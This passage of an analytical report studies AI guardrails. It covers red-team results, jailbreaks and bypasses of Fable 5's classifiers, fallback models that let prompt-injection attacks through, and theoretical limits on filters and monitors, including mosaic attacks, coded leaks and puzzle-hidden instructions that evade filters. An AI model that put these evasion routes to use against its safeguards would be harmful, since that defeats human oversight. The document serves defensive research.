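| Benign | Debugging, log analysis, fixing known flaws | Allow, with some mistaken blocks |

Because of this margin, an attacker who gets slightly past the classifier's boundary usually reaches only low-risk material and has to get much further to reach anything dangerous. The margin also blocks some legitimate security work. Valentina Palmiotti, who heads offensive research at IBM's X-Force, complained that Fable rejected even a request to read a blog post. Matt Suiche, a security veteran, found that the words "write secure code" were enough to trigger the safeguards.

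In biology, the margin covered almost the whole subject. Anthropic says refining the classifier first would have delayed the release by weeks or months.

### What testers found before the launch

Anthropic and several outside groups attacked the safeguards before release. SC Media collected the main results from Anthropic's announcement and its system card, the safety report that accompanies each model.

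| Test | Effort | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's automated attacker, on mostly simple cyber tasks | Up to 400 turns per task | 5.4% attack success rate |
| Public bug bounty | About 100,000 attempts over an estimated 1,000 hours | Two jailbreaks, each limited to a simple task |
| Private bug bounty | 2,000 submissions | No jailbreaks |
| 10a Labs, using Opus 4.8 behind Fable's safeguards | 20 hours | Failed to create ransomware |
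| Trajectory Labs, using Opus 4.8 behind an earlier version of the safeguards | Five days | Exploited a flaw in the Firefox browser |
| UK AI Security Institute (AISI) | About two days | A jailbreak for single requests, later extended to some multi-step tool use |

None of the testers found a universal jailbreak. But AISI, a government body, needed only a few hours to get answers to single requests about finding and exploiting software flaws, though it didn't manage to complete a long attack. AISI warned against using that time to judge how strong the safeguards were, because its testing window was short and it had to adapt its methods to a new kind of task. Still, Anthropic knew when it released the model that skilled testers could get some forbidden answers out of it. The model's system card described breaking the cybersecurity safeguards as "extremely difficult (though not impossible)".

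Anthropic said at the launch that it probably couldn't completely prevent universal jailbreaks. It aimed to make them slow and costly enough that it could detect them before anyone used them at scale. Etay Maor of the security company Cato Networks told SC Media that such protections were "speed bumps rather than barricades" and were unlikely to stop attackers with time, money and a strong motive.

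Anthropic's automated attacker also succeeded in 56.6% of attempts against Opus 4.8, the model that received Fable's blocked requests. That is about ten times its success rate against Fable. Because Opus 4.8 is clearly easier to misuse, sending blocked requests to it protected the public only to the extent that it is less capable than Fable.

### Three days in June

Shortly after the launch, a well-known jailbreaker who uses the name Pliny the Liberator announced on X that they had "liberated" Fable 5. The screenshots included answers about cybersecurity, chemistry, explosives and psychological manipulation. An Anthropic spokesperson, quoted in SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*, replied that the safety systems had not been jailbroken. According to the company, Fable hadn't written some of the answers, and the rest contained only general information from public sources.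 Pliny had coaxed the model into continuing after it refused, which works on nearly all language models, but the classifiers ran separately and were still active.

If Anthropic is right, Pliny got past the model's safety training, so only the classifiers could have stopped the answers, and they didn't. The content may have been too harmless to flag, or the subject may have been outside their scope, as psychological manipulation seems to have been. Or the classifiers may have missed something they should have flagged. The screenshots aren't enough to tell which, but Anthropic said a wider review of recent use had found no dangerous content produced by getting around the safeguards.

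At 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on June 12, Anthropic received a US government order that barred all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, wherever they lived. The order applied even to Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The company could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone. A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the order, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026), which called the order unprecedented.

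### How serious was the bypass?

Anthropic first described the bypass on June 12, when it said it had seen a demonstration in which Fable identified a small number of minor software flaws that were already known. The company said this was a narrow jailbreak at most and did not justify recalling a product used by hundreds of millions of people. On June 30, it added that, in one case, Fable had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw.

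By then, Anthropic had tried the same tasks on other models. Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could all find the same flaws. All eight models it tested on the exploit code could produce the same demonstration, including Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025. It concluded that the bypass had exposed no capability unique to its strongest models.

This is good evidence that Amazon's findings gave attackers nothing new. It is less informative about what the technique could have produced on a harder target, where the weaker models would have failed. The exploit code also seems at odds with Anthropic's account. The company placed the bypassed behaviour within the safety margin and described it as routine defensive work, but its own list puts writing exploits in the high-risk category. The two descriptions don't necessarily conflict, because a short demonstration may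 be far from a usable exploit.

The government's reasons are harder to assess. According to Anthropic, officials cited national security in the letter without giving details, and by June 12 had presented only verbal evidence of a jailbreak. Sobhan (2026) reports in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that officials also asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners. This request suggests that they were concerned about more than one flaw in Anthropic's guardrail.

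On June 26, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic that their negotiations had brought "significant progress", and the government let some US organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the remaining controls four days later. In *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, Bove (2026) described the result as a fragile truce.

Anthropic also reports that researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested both the original and the repaired safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department, which had sent the order, so its agreement would be some evidence of their strength. But Anthropic gives only its own summary of CAISI's opinion, without the test results. Amazon helped review the evidence and later joined the effort to draft a common scale for jailbreaks. Its involvement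 is consistent with either view of how serious its discovery was.

Anthropic objected more broadly that every safeguard in the industry has narrow holes, and that a rule of recalling models over a single hole would therefore stop nearly all new releases. The evidence on bypass rates supports the first claim. But if narrow holes are unavoidable, releasing a dangerous model can be justified only if attackers can gain little through them, and outsiders had to take Anthropic's word for much of that.

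### Which defence failed

Besides the classifiers, Anthropic relied on safety training and analysed patterns of misuse afterwards. It also began to keep all traffic for 30 days to study new attacks.

For the behaviour that Amazon found, though, the classifiers were probably the only layer that could have stopped the answer in time. Anthropic offers the same underlying model to defenders so that they can find software flaws, so the model itself would probably not have refused. Later analysis can lead to a ban or a better classifier, but it can't take back an answer already given. Anthropic responded by retraining a classifier, which fits this reading. The guardrail was therefore close to a sole defence in this area, and one working technique was enough to get the answers out.

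We can't calculate a bypass rate from this case because Anthropic doesn't say how many attempts Amazon's researchers made or how many failed. We also don't know whether the offline monitoring would have caught a criminal using the same technique before they did any damage. The classifiers had access to requests and activations as well as outputs, so the failure doesn't show how a check on outputs alone would have performed.

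### The repair and its price

Anthropic worked with the government to train a new classifier aimed at the behaviour in Amazon's report. The classifier blocks the technique in over 99% of cases. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) and other news reports repeated this figure when the model returned. Anthropic says the answers that still get through may not be detailed enough to help an attacker.

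The 99% applies to one known technique. It doesn't measure how well the classifier stops techniques that nobody has reported yet, or how much Amazon's technique would need to change to work again. Attackers can also try repeatedly, and even a 1% chance of success per try can add up.

Anthropic acknowledged that the new classifier would flag harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, but it didn't say by how much. Retraining had the same side effect on the detector for web pages, where it was probably stronger.

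In July, many users complained that Fable had become less intelligent. The blogger paddo (2026) reports in *The Cage Is in the Table Now* that an outside benchmarking group took a day to find the cause. A classifier was sending the hardest tasks to Opus 4.8, and Fable itself had not changed.

The repair took about two and a half weeks, with the model offline throughout. Few operators could keep a model offline for that long, so most would have to keep using a faulty guardrail while they worked on a new one. Anthropic has since opened a programme on HackerOne for reporting cyber jailbreaks, and says it is setting up a team to watch the main reporting channels around the clock. For the most severe jailbreaks, it promises to start deploying preliminary fixes as soon as it has confirmed the severity.

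### A proposed scale for jailbreaks

Part of the trouble in June was that Anthropic and the government had no agreed way to say how bad a jailbreak was. Anthropic has since drafted a Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale with partners that include Amazon, Microsoft and Google. It runs from CJS-0 (informational) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. Assessors score a jailbreak on four questions:

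- Capability gain: how far does it take attackers beyond the tools they already have?
- Breadth: on how many different targets or kinds of attack does it work?
- Ease of weaponization: how little effort and skill does it take to turn the technique into a working attack?
- Discoverability: how easily could an attacker get hold of the technique?

They add up the scores to get a provisional level. They can't lower it, but they can raise it if the formula seems to underestimate the danger, for example when a narrow technique has revealed a critical flaw in widely used software.

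Anthropic's worked example uses Log4Shell, a severe flaw in a common piece of logging software that became public in December 2021. If someone jailbreaks a present-day model and gets it to find Log4Shell, the capability gain is 0 because every security scanner already detects the flaw. That score ends the scoring, and the jailbreak is rated CJS-0 however easy or well known the technique is. The same jailbreak would have received a higher level if it had found the flaw in December 2021, before any other tool could.

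By Anthropic's account, Amazon's technique would probably also score zero on capability gain and be rated CJS-0. The government had treated the technique as grounds for export controls.

The severity score therefore depends heavily on the first question, which the developer will often answer. Assessors also have to judge what a technique could produce, though they may have only a few examples of its output. Because they compare the gain with what other tools offer, a jailbreak's severity falls whenever a competitor releases a stronger model. Before the launch, Anthropic predicted that other companies could release models as capable as Mythos, with fewer protections, within six to twelve months. If that happens, many jailbreaks of Fable 5 will drop towards CJS-0 even though its guardrail is no better. The score is a reasonable measure of added risk, but a low score doesn't show that the guardrail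 is strong.

### Fewer blocks from August onwards

The August update was a planned correction to June's very broad classifier, and it cut biology fallbacks by about 85%. Anthropic rewrote the classifier's constitution to describe harmless uses in much more detail, asked experts inside and outside the company for comments, and retrained the classifier. Questions about symptoms, laboratory results and schoolwork now mostly reach Fable. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to a weaker model, so professional biologists gained little.

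Some of this difficulty will remain no matter how good the classifier becomes. Anthropic gives the example of captopril, a drug for high blood pressure. To develop it, scientists isolated the components of snake venom that make a victim's blood pressure collapse. A drug company and a poisoner could send identical requests for help with such work.

Anthropic released Fable 5.1 on September 1, within three months of the export controls. It changed the cybersecurity rules to let every user search source code for vulnerabilities, which is most of what Fable 5 had done in Amazon's report and much of the behaviour that had led to the controls. Fable 5.1 still blocks users from writing exploits and from searching compiled programs for flaws. Attackers are more likely to need the second ability because they often lack the source code.

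Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 reports that the classifiers scored perfectly on a test of harmful cyber requests. A perfect score can't show weaknesses, so the figures on harmless work are more informative. Anthropic sampled cyber-related sessions from users of two older models and had a language model pick out the purely defensive ones. Fable 5.1 blocked far fewer of these than Fable 5 had at launch, but more than Opus 5. Anthropic had kept a wide safety margin because the new model is better at cyberattacks.

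The tests with active attackers went well for the safeguards:

| Tester | Effort | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's automated attacker | Up to 400 calls per task | About as robust as Fable 5 |
| Trajectory Labs | 74 hours, over 6,500 requests | No working exploit from Fable 5.1 alone |
| 10a Labs | Over 6,700 prompts | Nothing usable as a weapon |
| Gray Swan's automated attacker, asking for information | 100 harmful and 100 dual-use queries | Useful answers to two dual-use queries |
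| Gray Swan's automated attacker, on known flaws | 24 scenarios | Flaws identified, but no working exploits |

Trajectory Labs produced four working exploits, each with help from a second, weaker model. Fable gave only answers that Anthropic's policy allows, and the testers got them without telling it the overall goal. When they did state the goal, the safeguards blocked the request. Anthropic expects that less capable models could have achieved the same without Fable, but it doesn't report testing this. A guardrail that checks each conversation separately has no obvious way to stop such a project, because no single conversation breaks a rule.

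Anthropic says it has found no evidence of a critical jailbreak for Fable 5.1. This does not rule out a jailbreak rated high on Anthropic's own severity scale.

### The weaker model behind the fallback

paddo points to another result in the same system card. Anthropic ran some of its tests with the fallback switched on, including attacks in which someone plants malicious instructions in material that an AI agent reads. In one coding test with a strong automated attacker, the classifiers sent 64% of requests to a fallback model, and every successful attack came from a fallback model's response. None succeeded in the 2,826 responses that Fable 5.1 wrote itself. In a test of agents operating a computer, 21 of the 29 successful attacks involved a fallback model, nearly always Opus 4.8.

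The comparison isn't quite fair to Opus 4.8, because the classifiers had sent it the requests that looked most dangerous, and Fable might also have failed on some of them. But Anthropic concludes that Fable 5.1 with its fallbacks behaves slightly worse than the model alone, because the fallback models answer some requests that the stronger model would have refused. The guardrail therefore removed some of the protection that safety training provided. Refusing flagged requests instead of sending them to a fallback model would avoid this, but users would get no answer.

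The fallback also makes the product less useful for harmless work. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a set of 66 difficult computing tasks in areas such as physics simulation and formal proof, Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9% and Fable 5.1 scored 55.8%. The set contains no cybersecurity tasks, according to paddo. Anthropic attributes the gap to an earlier, less precise version of the cybersecurity safeguards, which intervened in some tasks.

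Fable 5.2 came out on November 9 and again shared its underlying model with its restricted twin. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* that, in early testing, Fable 5.2 blocked about 55% fewer requests than Fable 5.1, including about 60% fewer in cybersecurity and 40% fewer in biology. If nearly all blocks fall into these two areas, the figures imply that cybersecurity accounted for about three-quarters of Fable 5.1's blocks.

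Anthropic says the new safeguards are as robust as the old ones. The drop in blocks fits that claim, but a smaller safety margin would produce the same drop. Fable 5.2 still blocks penetration testing, exploit writing and most biology research. Opus 5 answers the blocked biology requests, while blocked cybersecurity requests still go to Opus 4.8.

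## What no guardrail can guarantee

Anthropic could retrain Fable 5's classifier to block the technique that Amazon's researchers found, but it couldn't promise that no other technique would work, partly because nobody can test every request. Several mathematical results also show that no guardrail can enforce certain rules without mistakes. But each result depends on assumptions about the model, the rule or the attacker, and none gives an error rate for a real guardrail in ordinary use.

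### When a perfect guard exists

The clearest result comes from Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026), in *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard*. They treat every output as a string, a finite sequence of characters. A policy is a set of forbidden strings, and all other strings are permitted. A guard is a program that receives a prompt and the model's output and, after a finite time, either blocks the output or passes it. Guards can have three properties:

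- A sound guard blocks every forbidden output that the model can produce.
- A permissive guard passes every permitted output that the model can produce.
- An exact guard is both sound and permissive.

A guard can easily be sound by blocking everything or permissive by passing everything. An exact guard would have a bypass rate and a false positive rate of zero on every possible test.

The theorem assumes that the model can produce every string, given the right prompt and random choices. An exact guard then exists if and only if the policy is decidable, meaning that a single algorithm can correctly determine, for any string and in finite time, whether the policy forbids it.

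If such an algorithm exists, the operator can simply use it as the guard. For the other direction, suppose that someone has an exact guard. The following procedure then decides the policy:

1. Take any string $w$.
2. Go through all combinations of prompts and random choices in a fixed order, running the model on each, until it produces $w$. The search must end, because the model can produce every string.
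3. Give the guard $w$ and the prompt that led to it.
4. If the guard blocks $w$, the policy forbids it. If the guard passes $w$, the policy permits it.

The second step could take longer than the age of the universe, but the proof holds as long as the step eventually ends. An exact guard would therefore provide an algorithm for deciding the policy, so no exact guard can exist for a policy that no algorithm can decide.

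A guard for an undecidable policy must also make infinitely many mistakes. If it made only a hundred, a programmer could add a list of a hundred corrections, and the corrected guard would decide the policy. The mistakes are all wrongly blocked outputs if the guard is sound, and all missed violations if it is permissive. Using a language model as the guard doesn't avoid the problem. A guard that makes random choices will still be wrong at least half the time on some output.

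Amer and colleagues derive the theorem from work by Kurt Gödel, Alan Turing and Henry Rice between 1931 and 1953. They point out that computer scientists had already proved something very similar about checking programs. Their contribution is mainly to state what these earlier theorems do and don't imply for guardrails.

### A banned phrase and a program's behaviour

Suppose a rule forbids any text containing a phrase from a fixed list. An exact guard exists for this rule, because a program can check the text by reading it once, character by character, and tracking how much of each phrase it has matched so far.

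Suppose the rule forbids any program that would delete a file when run. No algorithm can apply this rule correctly to every program. If one could, we could use it to find out whether any program $M$ ever finishes. We would build a longer program that first does $M$'s calculations without touching any files and then, if $M$ finishes, deletes a file. The longer program breaks the rule exactly when $M$ finishes, so checking it against the rule would tell us whether $M$ finishes. But Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can determine this for every program.

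For example, $M$ might search the whole numbers for a counterexample to an unproved conjecture and stop if it finds one. To judge the longer program correctly, the guard would have to settle the conjecture. It would also have to settle every other conjecture of the same form.

No algorithm can confirm that each safe program is safe, although one can eventually identify every harmful program by running it. If a program deletes a file, it has clearly broken the rule. But a program that has run for a year without deleting anything might still delete a file the next day.

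Small changes to a rule can make it decidable or undecidable, as the table shows.

| Rule | Can an algorithm apply it to every text? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| No phrases from a fixed list | Yes | One pass through the text is enough |
| No program that deletes a file within its first million steps | Yes | Run it for a million steps and see |
| No program that ever deletes a file | No | It would reveal whether any program finishes |
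| No false statements about addition alone | Yes | A known procedure settles all such statements |
| No false statements of arithmetic, with both addition and multiplication | No | It would contradict Gödel's incompleteness theorem |

The rules that matter most to AI companies, such as a ban on useful help with chemical weapons, don't fit neatly into this table. Amer and colleagues prove a related result about messages that lead a reader to do something harmful. But their theorem assumes a reader who carries out any program exactly, with unlimited time and memory, and they say it is not a theorem about persuasion. A ban on help with weapons would need a precise definition before anyone could prove whether it is decidable.

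### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem is about how many mistakes a guard makes, and it doesn't determine how often they occur. Suppose an operator knows how often each output appears in ordinary traffic. Some finite list of outputs, possibly very long, covers more than 99% of that traffic. A guard that passes only the permitted outputs on this list will never let a forbidden output through. It will wrongly block infinitely many permitted outputs, but together these make up less than 1% of the traffic. To build this guard, however, someone has to know which outputs on the list the policy permits. If the policy is undecidable, no single algorithm can work this out for every possible list.

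A low error rate in ordinary traffic, however, says little about attackers, who look for the mistakes. Amer and colleagues express this with a simple lower bound. Let $\alpha$ be the share of uses that come from an attacker, $\sigma$ the chance that the attacker gets a forbidden output past the guard, and $\lambda$ the least damage that such an output does. The expected damage per use is then at least

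$$\alpha\,\sigma\,\lambda.$$

If one use in a million comes from an attacker who succeeds half the time, and each success does at least $1 million of damage, the expected damage is at least 50 cents per use, however accurate the guard is for everyone else.

Real models also can't produce every string, because they stop at some maximum length. This leaves a finite number of possible outputs, so a complete table of verdicts would be an exact guard. Nobody could build that table, because a model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens has $10^{5000}$ possible sequences of 1,000 tokens. The theorem doesn't rule out a smaller program that gives the same verdicts, so a practical exact guard might exist for a deployed model. But if the full policy is undecidable, no algorithm can take any length limit and produce an exact guard for it.

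An operator can have a sound guard if they are willing to block some permitted outputs. An airline's chatbot would lose little if it could choose only from 200 replies that staff had approved, but a general assistant with the same restriction would be almost useless. Some guards can also be proved sound, such as one that blocks everything. But if a policy forbids infinitely many strings, no algorithm can determine from an arbitrary guard's code whether the guard is sound.

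### Stopping an action instead of predicting it

Some rules that no guardrail can enforce exactly by reading a program's text are easy to enforce while the program runs. An action monitor checks each action before the program takes it and can stop the program. To enforce the rule against deleting files, it stops the program just before its first deletion. It catches every deletion without interfering with programs that don't attempt one.

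A guard that reads the program built from $M$ before it runs has to work out whether $M$ will ever finish, but a monitor that watches the program run does not. If $M$ finishes, the program tries to delete the file and the monitor stops it, and if $M$ runs forever, the program never gets as far as trying.

Amer and colleagues prove that an exact monitor for a rule exists if and only if an algorithm can tell, from a finite list of actions, whether those actions break the rule. For a ban on certain actions, the algorithm only has to check whether any of them is on the list. The theory goes back to Fred Schneider, who showed in 2000 that if a monitor can only stop a program, it can enforce only rules of the kind "this must never happen". Such a monitor can't enforce a rule that a program must eventually make a backup, because stopping the program doesn't create one.

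The guarantee holds only if the operator specifies every harmful action, and the monitor observes every action and can stop it in time. It fails if the program can reach the disk by a route that the monitor doesn't cover.

A monitor also gives no advantage over an output guardrail when the harm lies in the text itself. A chatbot's only action is to send its answer, so a monitor would have to decide beforehand whether the answer is forbidden, as an output guardrail does. The same problem can arise when an AI agent writes a file, since writing files is an ordinary action and the harm may be in the contents. If someone later runs that file on a computer with its own monitor, that monitor can still stop a harmful action. This is a reason to limit what an agent can do as well as check what it writes.

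### Vassilev's argument from Gödel

Apostol Vassilev, a scientist at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), makes a much broader claim in *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (Vassilev, 2025). He argues that no finite set of guardrails can resist every adversarial prompt. The journal version (Vassilev, 2026) appeared in *IEEE Security & Privacy* in May. NIST brought the claim to a wider audience in June with a press release, *Mathematical Proof Supports Transition to a Continuous-Monitor-and-Update Security Model...*, which stated that some prompt can always get an AI system to break its rules. Vassilev mostly discusses checks on prompts, but he intends the argument to cover checks on outputs too.

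The proof in the 2025 preprint adapts a version of Gödel's theorem by the mathematician Gregory Chaitin:

1. Let $\Gamma$ be the set of prompts that the policy "deems unacceptable and blocks". This set is infinite, because anyone can make a forbidden prompt longer by adding harmless text.
2. Choose a large number $n$. For a prompt $x$ in $\Gamma$, consider the statement "every algorithm that outputs $x$ is longer than $n$". There are only finitely many algorithms of length $n$ or less, and each outputs at most one prompt, so the statement is true for infinitely many prompts in $\Gamma$.
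3. Suppose that a checker could verify a proof of this statement for some prompt. A program could then search through all prompts in $\Gamma$ and all possible proofs, and output the first prompt for which the checker accepts a proof.
4. This program consists of a fixed piece of code plus the number $n$, which takes only about $\log_2 n$ bits to write. If $n$ is a million and the fixed code takes 10,000 bits, the whole program takes about 10,020 bits. It therefore outputs a prompt that, according to the verified proof, no program shorter than a million bits can output.
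5. This is a contradiction, so the checker can't verify the statement for any prompt, although the statement is true for infinitely many of them.

The reasoning holds up to this point, but it doesn't support Vassilev's conclusion that some adversarial prompts will evade any policy. The unprovable statement is about how long a program must be to output the prompt, and a guardrail can block the prompt without establishing this. Every prompt in the argument also comes from $\Gamma$, so the policy already blocks it. Earlier in the preprint, Vassilev gives a more relevant example of a statement to check, that $x$ is an adversarial prompt and unacceptable under the policy, but the proof doesn't show that any statement of this kind is unprovable.

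The claim that every finite set of guardrails has a hole is false unless the guardrails must also let harmless requests through. Suppose a guardrail blocks every prompt containing the word "bomb". It blocks infinitely many prompts, even though no checker can prove, for many of the longer ones, how long a program must be to output them. A guardrail that blocks every prompt also satisfies each step of the argument, and nothing evades it. That guardrail would be useless, but this is why Amer and colleagues distinguish a sound guard from an exact one.

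Vassilev also gives a version of the theorem for real systems, which limit prompt length. In the proof, Vassilev considers the case where short algorithms can output every blocked prompt, which would make the statement about length false for all those prompts. Vassilev treats the theorem as satisfied in this case because the checker can't verify a false statement, but the theorem requires a true statement that the checker can't verify.

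No one seems to have published a criticism or reply by early December 2026. Amer and colleagues compare their theorem with more than a dozen earlier results but don't mention Vassilev's.

His conclusion may still be right for guardrails that people would want to use. Adaptive attackers have beaten most of the defences that researchers have tested against them, and Amer and colleagues' theorem shows that certain precisely defined rules can't be enforced exactly. NIST gives good advice that doesn't depend on the proof. It recommends constantly searching for new attacks, continually updating guardrails, and preparing to limit the damage and recover quickly when an attack succeeds. The aim is to make new attacks require more resources than attackers have.

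### Harmless answers that combine into a harmful whole

Even an exact guard judges only one output at a time. *LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) describes mosaic prompt attacks, in which a user collects permitted answers in separate conversations and combines them into something the policy forbids. Ransomware, one of the paper's examples, can consist of functions that are each harmless by themselves. The guard would judge every answer correctly and still fail to prevent the harm. Trajectory Labs did something close to this when it built exploits partly from Fable 5.1's permitted answers.

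Even if the guard permits only two different answers, such as "yes" and "no", each answer can convey one bit, so enough answers could convey any text. A text of 1,000 characters, at eight bits each, would take 8,000 answers, or more than two years at ten requests a day. This assumes that the model can convert text into bits without mistakes and that no input guardrail blocks the requests. In principle, though, only a guard that always returns the same answer would prevent this kind of leak.

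Mosaic attacks work only if the user knows what to ask for and how to combine the answers. If the model supplied only single letters, for instance, the user would already have to know the forbidden text to arrange them. The risk is probably greatest when the pieces are hard to produce but easy to combine. Glukhov and colleagues say that this risk has to be assessed case by case, and warn that an AI agent's tools might combine harmless pieces without a skilled user.

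The attack also relies on the guard treating each conversation separately. An operator could analyse all of a user's conversations together, although this would work less well against someone who used several accounts or several companies' models. Glukhov and colleagues recommend treating the problem as one of computer security, with measures such as access controls and user monitoring.

They also prove a result about coded answers, which applies even when outputs have a maximum length. It assumes that the model can apply any code the user describes, that the guard has no information about which code the user has chosen, and that a coded version of a forbidden text is also forbidden if the user can decode it. For any permitted string and any forbidden one, some code turns the forbidden string into the permitted one. Because the user may have chosen that code, the guard has to block the permitted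 string as well. The same is true of every other permitted string, so the policy must either permit everything or forbid everything.

This is the "food flavorings" problem in its most extreme form. A table of verdicts would still be exact for bounded outputs if the forbidden strings were fixed, as Amer and colleagues assume, but here whether a string is forbidden depends on what its reader can decode.

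The proof makes demanding assumptions. Real models make mistakes with complicated codes, and an attacker normally has to choose a code before knowing the answer, so many of the codes in the proof would be useless to them. Glukhov and colleagues also acknowledge that the strict result doesn't cover systems that consider the input and output together, such as exchange classifiers, though these remain vulnerable to mosaic attacks.

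### Filters that would take too long

A guard might exist in principle but take far too long to run. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, study this problem with a tool from cryptography called a time-lock puzzle. Whoever creates the puzzle can find the solution quickly, but everyone else has to do a long calculation. A well-known version asks for

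$$r^{2^t} \bmod n,$$

where $n$ is the product of two prime numbers $p$ and $q$, and "mod $n$" means the remainder after division by $n$. Someone who knows only $n$ has to start with $r$ and square it $t$ times, and cryptographers assume that using more computers in parallel doesn't help. Someone who knows $p$ and $q$ can first replace the exponent $2^t$ with its remainder after division by $(p-1)(q-1)$.

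For example, let $p = 7$, $q = 11$, $r = 2$ and $t = 10$, so that $n = 77$. Squaring ten times and taking the remainder at each step gives 4, 16, 25, 9, 4, 16, 25, 9, 4 and 16. The shortcut is to divide $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ by 60, which leaves a remainder of 4, so the answer is $2^4 = 16$. If $t$ were a billion, repeated squaring would take a billion steps, but the shortcut would still be quick. Anyone could work out $p$ and $q$ from $n$ with primes this small, so real puzzles use very large ones.

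Ball and colleagues first apply the idea to input filters. They construct a model that can find an encrypted instruction in an innocent-looking prompt, solve the puzzle that unlocks it, and carry it out. A filter that runs much faster than the model, which is what operators usually want, can't distinguish these prompts from innocent ones. If the model shares a secret key with the attacker, even a much slower filter fails.

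Their theorem about outputs is stronger in one respect. They show that for any model there is a second model of similar speed, and a definition of harm, such that the second model's outputs are harmful but no efficient filter can distinguish them from the first model's harmless ones. A filter is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the model's, so it may run for longer than the model. It may read both the prompt and the output.

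This theorem, unlike that of Amer and colleagues, implies an error rate for the specially constructed model. A filter that can't distinguish harmful outputs from harmless ones must block both at about the same rate, so if it blocks 1% of the harmless outputs, it will catch only about 1% of the harmful ones.

Both theorems assume that time-lock puzzles are as hard as cryptographers think, which nobody has proved. A more serious limitation is that the proof constructs the model and the definition of harm to fit each other. An output counts as harmful if it contains a hidden puzzle with a harmful solution, and solving that puzzle would take far longer than any efficient filter could run. A criminal who received such an output couldn't solve the puzzle either. The theorem therefore poorly describes a weapons recipe, which a person must be able to understand and use.

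It fits better with harm that nobody recognises in advance. Ball and colleagues interpret their definition of harm as depending on an output's real-world effects. They give the example of a complicated business plan that cuts costs by subtly recommending that a company exclude certain clients. A filter might have no practical way to predict the consequences of such a plan.

They conclude that filters outside a model can't make it safe, but they have proved only that no method can provide an efficient and reliable filter for every possible model. A particular model may still have a good one. They accept that their constructed models may behave in contrived ways, but note that contrived weaknesses have led to real attacks before. In 2016, an attacker stole more than $60 million from a program on the Ethereum blockchain by exploiting a type of flaw that people had regarded as a theoretical curiosity.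 The results on input filters also assume that the filter lacks full access to the model's internals when it runs, so they don't directly apply to probes.

### Exact enforcement of the wrong rule

All these results take the policy as given, but an operator can enforce a policy exactly and still miss its purpose. For example, language models sometimes repeat passages from their training data, which can expose private information or infringe copyright. In *Preventing Verbatim Memorization in Language Models Gives a False Sense of Privacy* (2022), Ippolito and colleagues built a filter that prevented all verbatim copying, but the model still leaked training data in slightly altered form, in some cases even when the researchers hadn't changed their prompts.

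Other guardrails with fixed rules have the same weakness. Frost's tests could only show that his software follows the written policy, not that the policy covers everything harmful. AgentSpec, the rule-based guardrail for robots, presumably missed most attacks because its rules didn't cover them.

A policy can also cause harm by what it blocks. Amer and colleagues give the examples of a research tool that withholds a hypothesis needed to find a remedy, and a security tool that withholds an unfamiliar way to recognise a vulnerability. Suppose an operator promises to block every forbidden output and pass every permitted one whose absence could hurt someone. If any permitted output might be one that somebody needs, the guard has to pass all permitted outputs and block all forbidden ones. No guard can do this for an undecidable policy when the model can produce every string.

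Several different answers can often meet the same need, so the operator could avoid this problem by promising only that at least one of them will get through. Amer and colleagues don't claim that any particular filter has withheld vital information. But a doctor whose rare-disease case Fable 5 refused would have needed to get help elsewhere.

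## What a second layer adds, and when one is enough

Every practical guardrail misses something, so the usual advice is to put another defence behind it, which security engineers call defence in depth. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) argues that people who recommend layers rarely work out how much protection each one adds. The added protection depends mostly on whether the new layer misses the same things as the old one.

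### Two checks that each miss 10%

If two checks each miss 10% of harmful outputs and their errors are independent, the second misses a tenth of what the first lets through, so only 1% gets past both. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) gives an example that amounts to five independent safety techniques, each with a 1% chance of failing. The chance that all five fail together is one in ten billion.

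Errors are often not independent. Let $p_1$ and $p_2$ be the two bypass rates, and let $\rho$ be the correlation between the misses, which is 0 if they are independent. If the two bypass rates are equal, $\rho$ is 1 when both checks miss exactly the same outputs. The share that gets past both, as given by Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, is

$$p_1p_2 + \rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}.$$

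If two checks each miss 10% of harmful outputs and their misses have a correlation of 0.5, both miss $0.01 + 0.5 \times 0.09 = 0.055$, or 5.5%. That is more than five times the 1% that would get past two independent checks. The second check catches only 45% of what the first one missed, instead of 90%.

### Why guards miss the same things

Some harmful texts are hard for any guard to recognise, so two guards' errors overlap even if the guards have nothing in common. Suppose one harmful text in ten is well disguised, and each guard misses 55% of the disguised texts and 5% of the rest, or 10% overall. If the guards' errors are independent within each group, both miss $0.1 \times 0.55^2 + 0.9 \times 0.05^2$, or about 3.3% of all harmful texts. The correlation between their errors is then 0.25.

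Guards built from language models usually have a lot in common, because their developers train them on much of the same internet text with similar methods, and sometimes start from the same base model. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. Models from the same company shared wrong answers more often. So did more accurate models, even from different companies, which suggests that using two of the best models is not a reliable way to get different mistakes.

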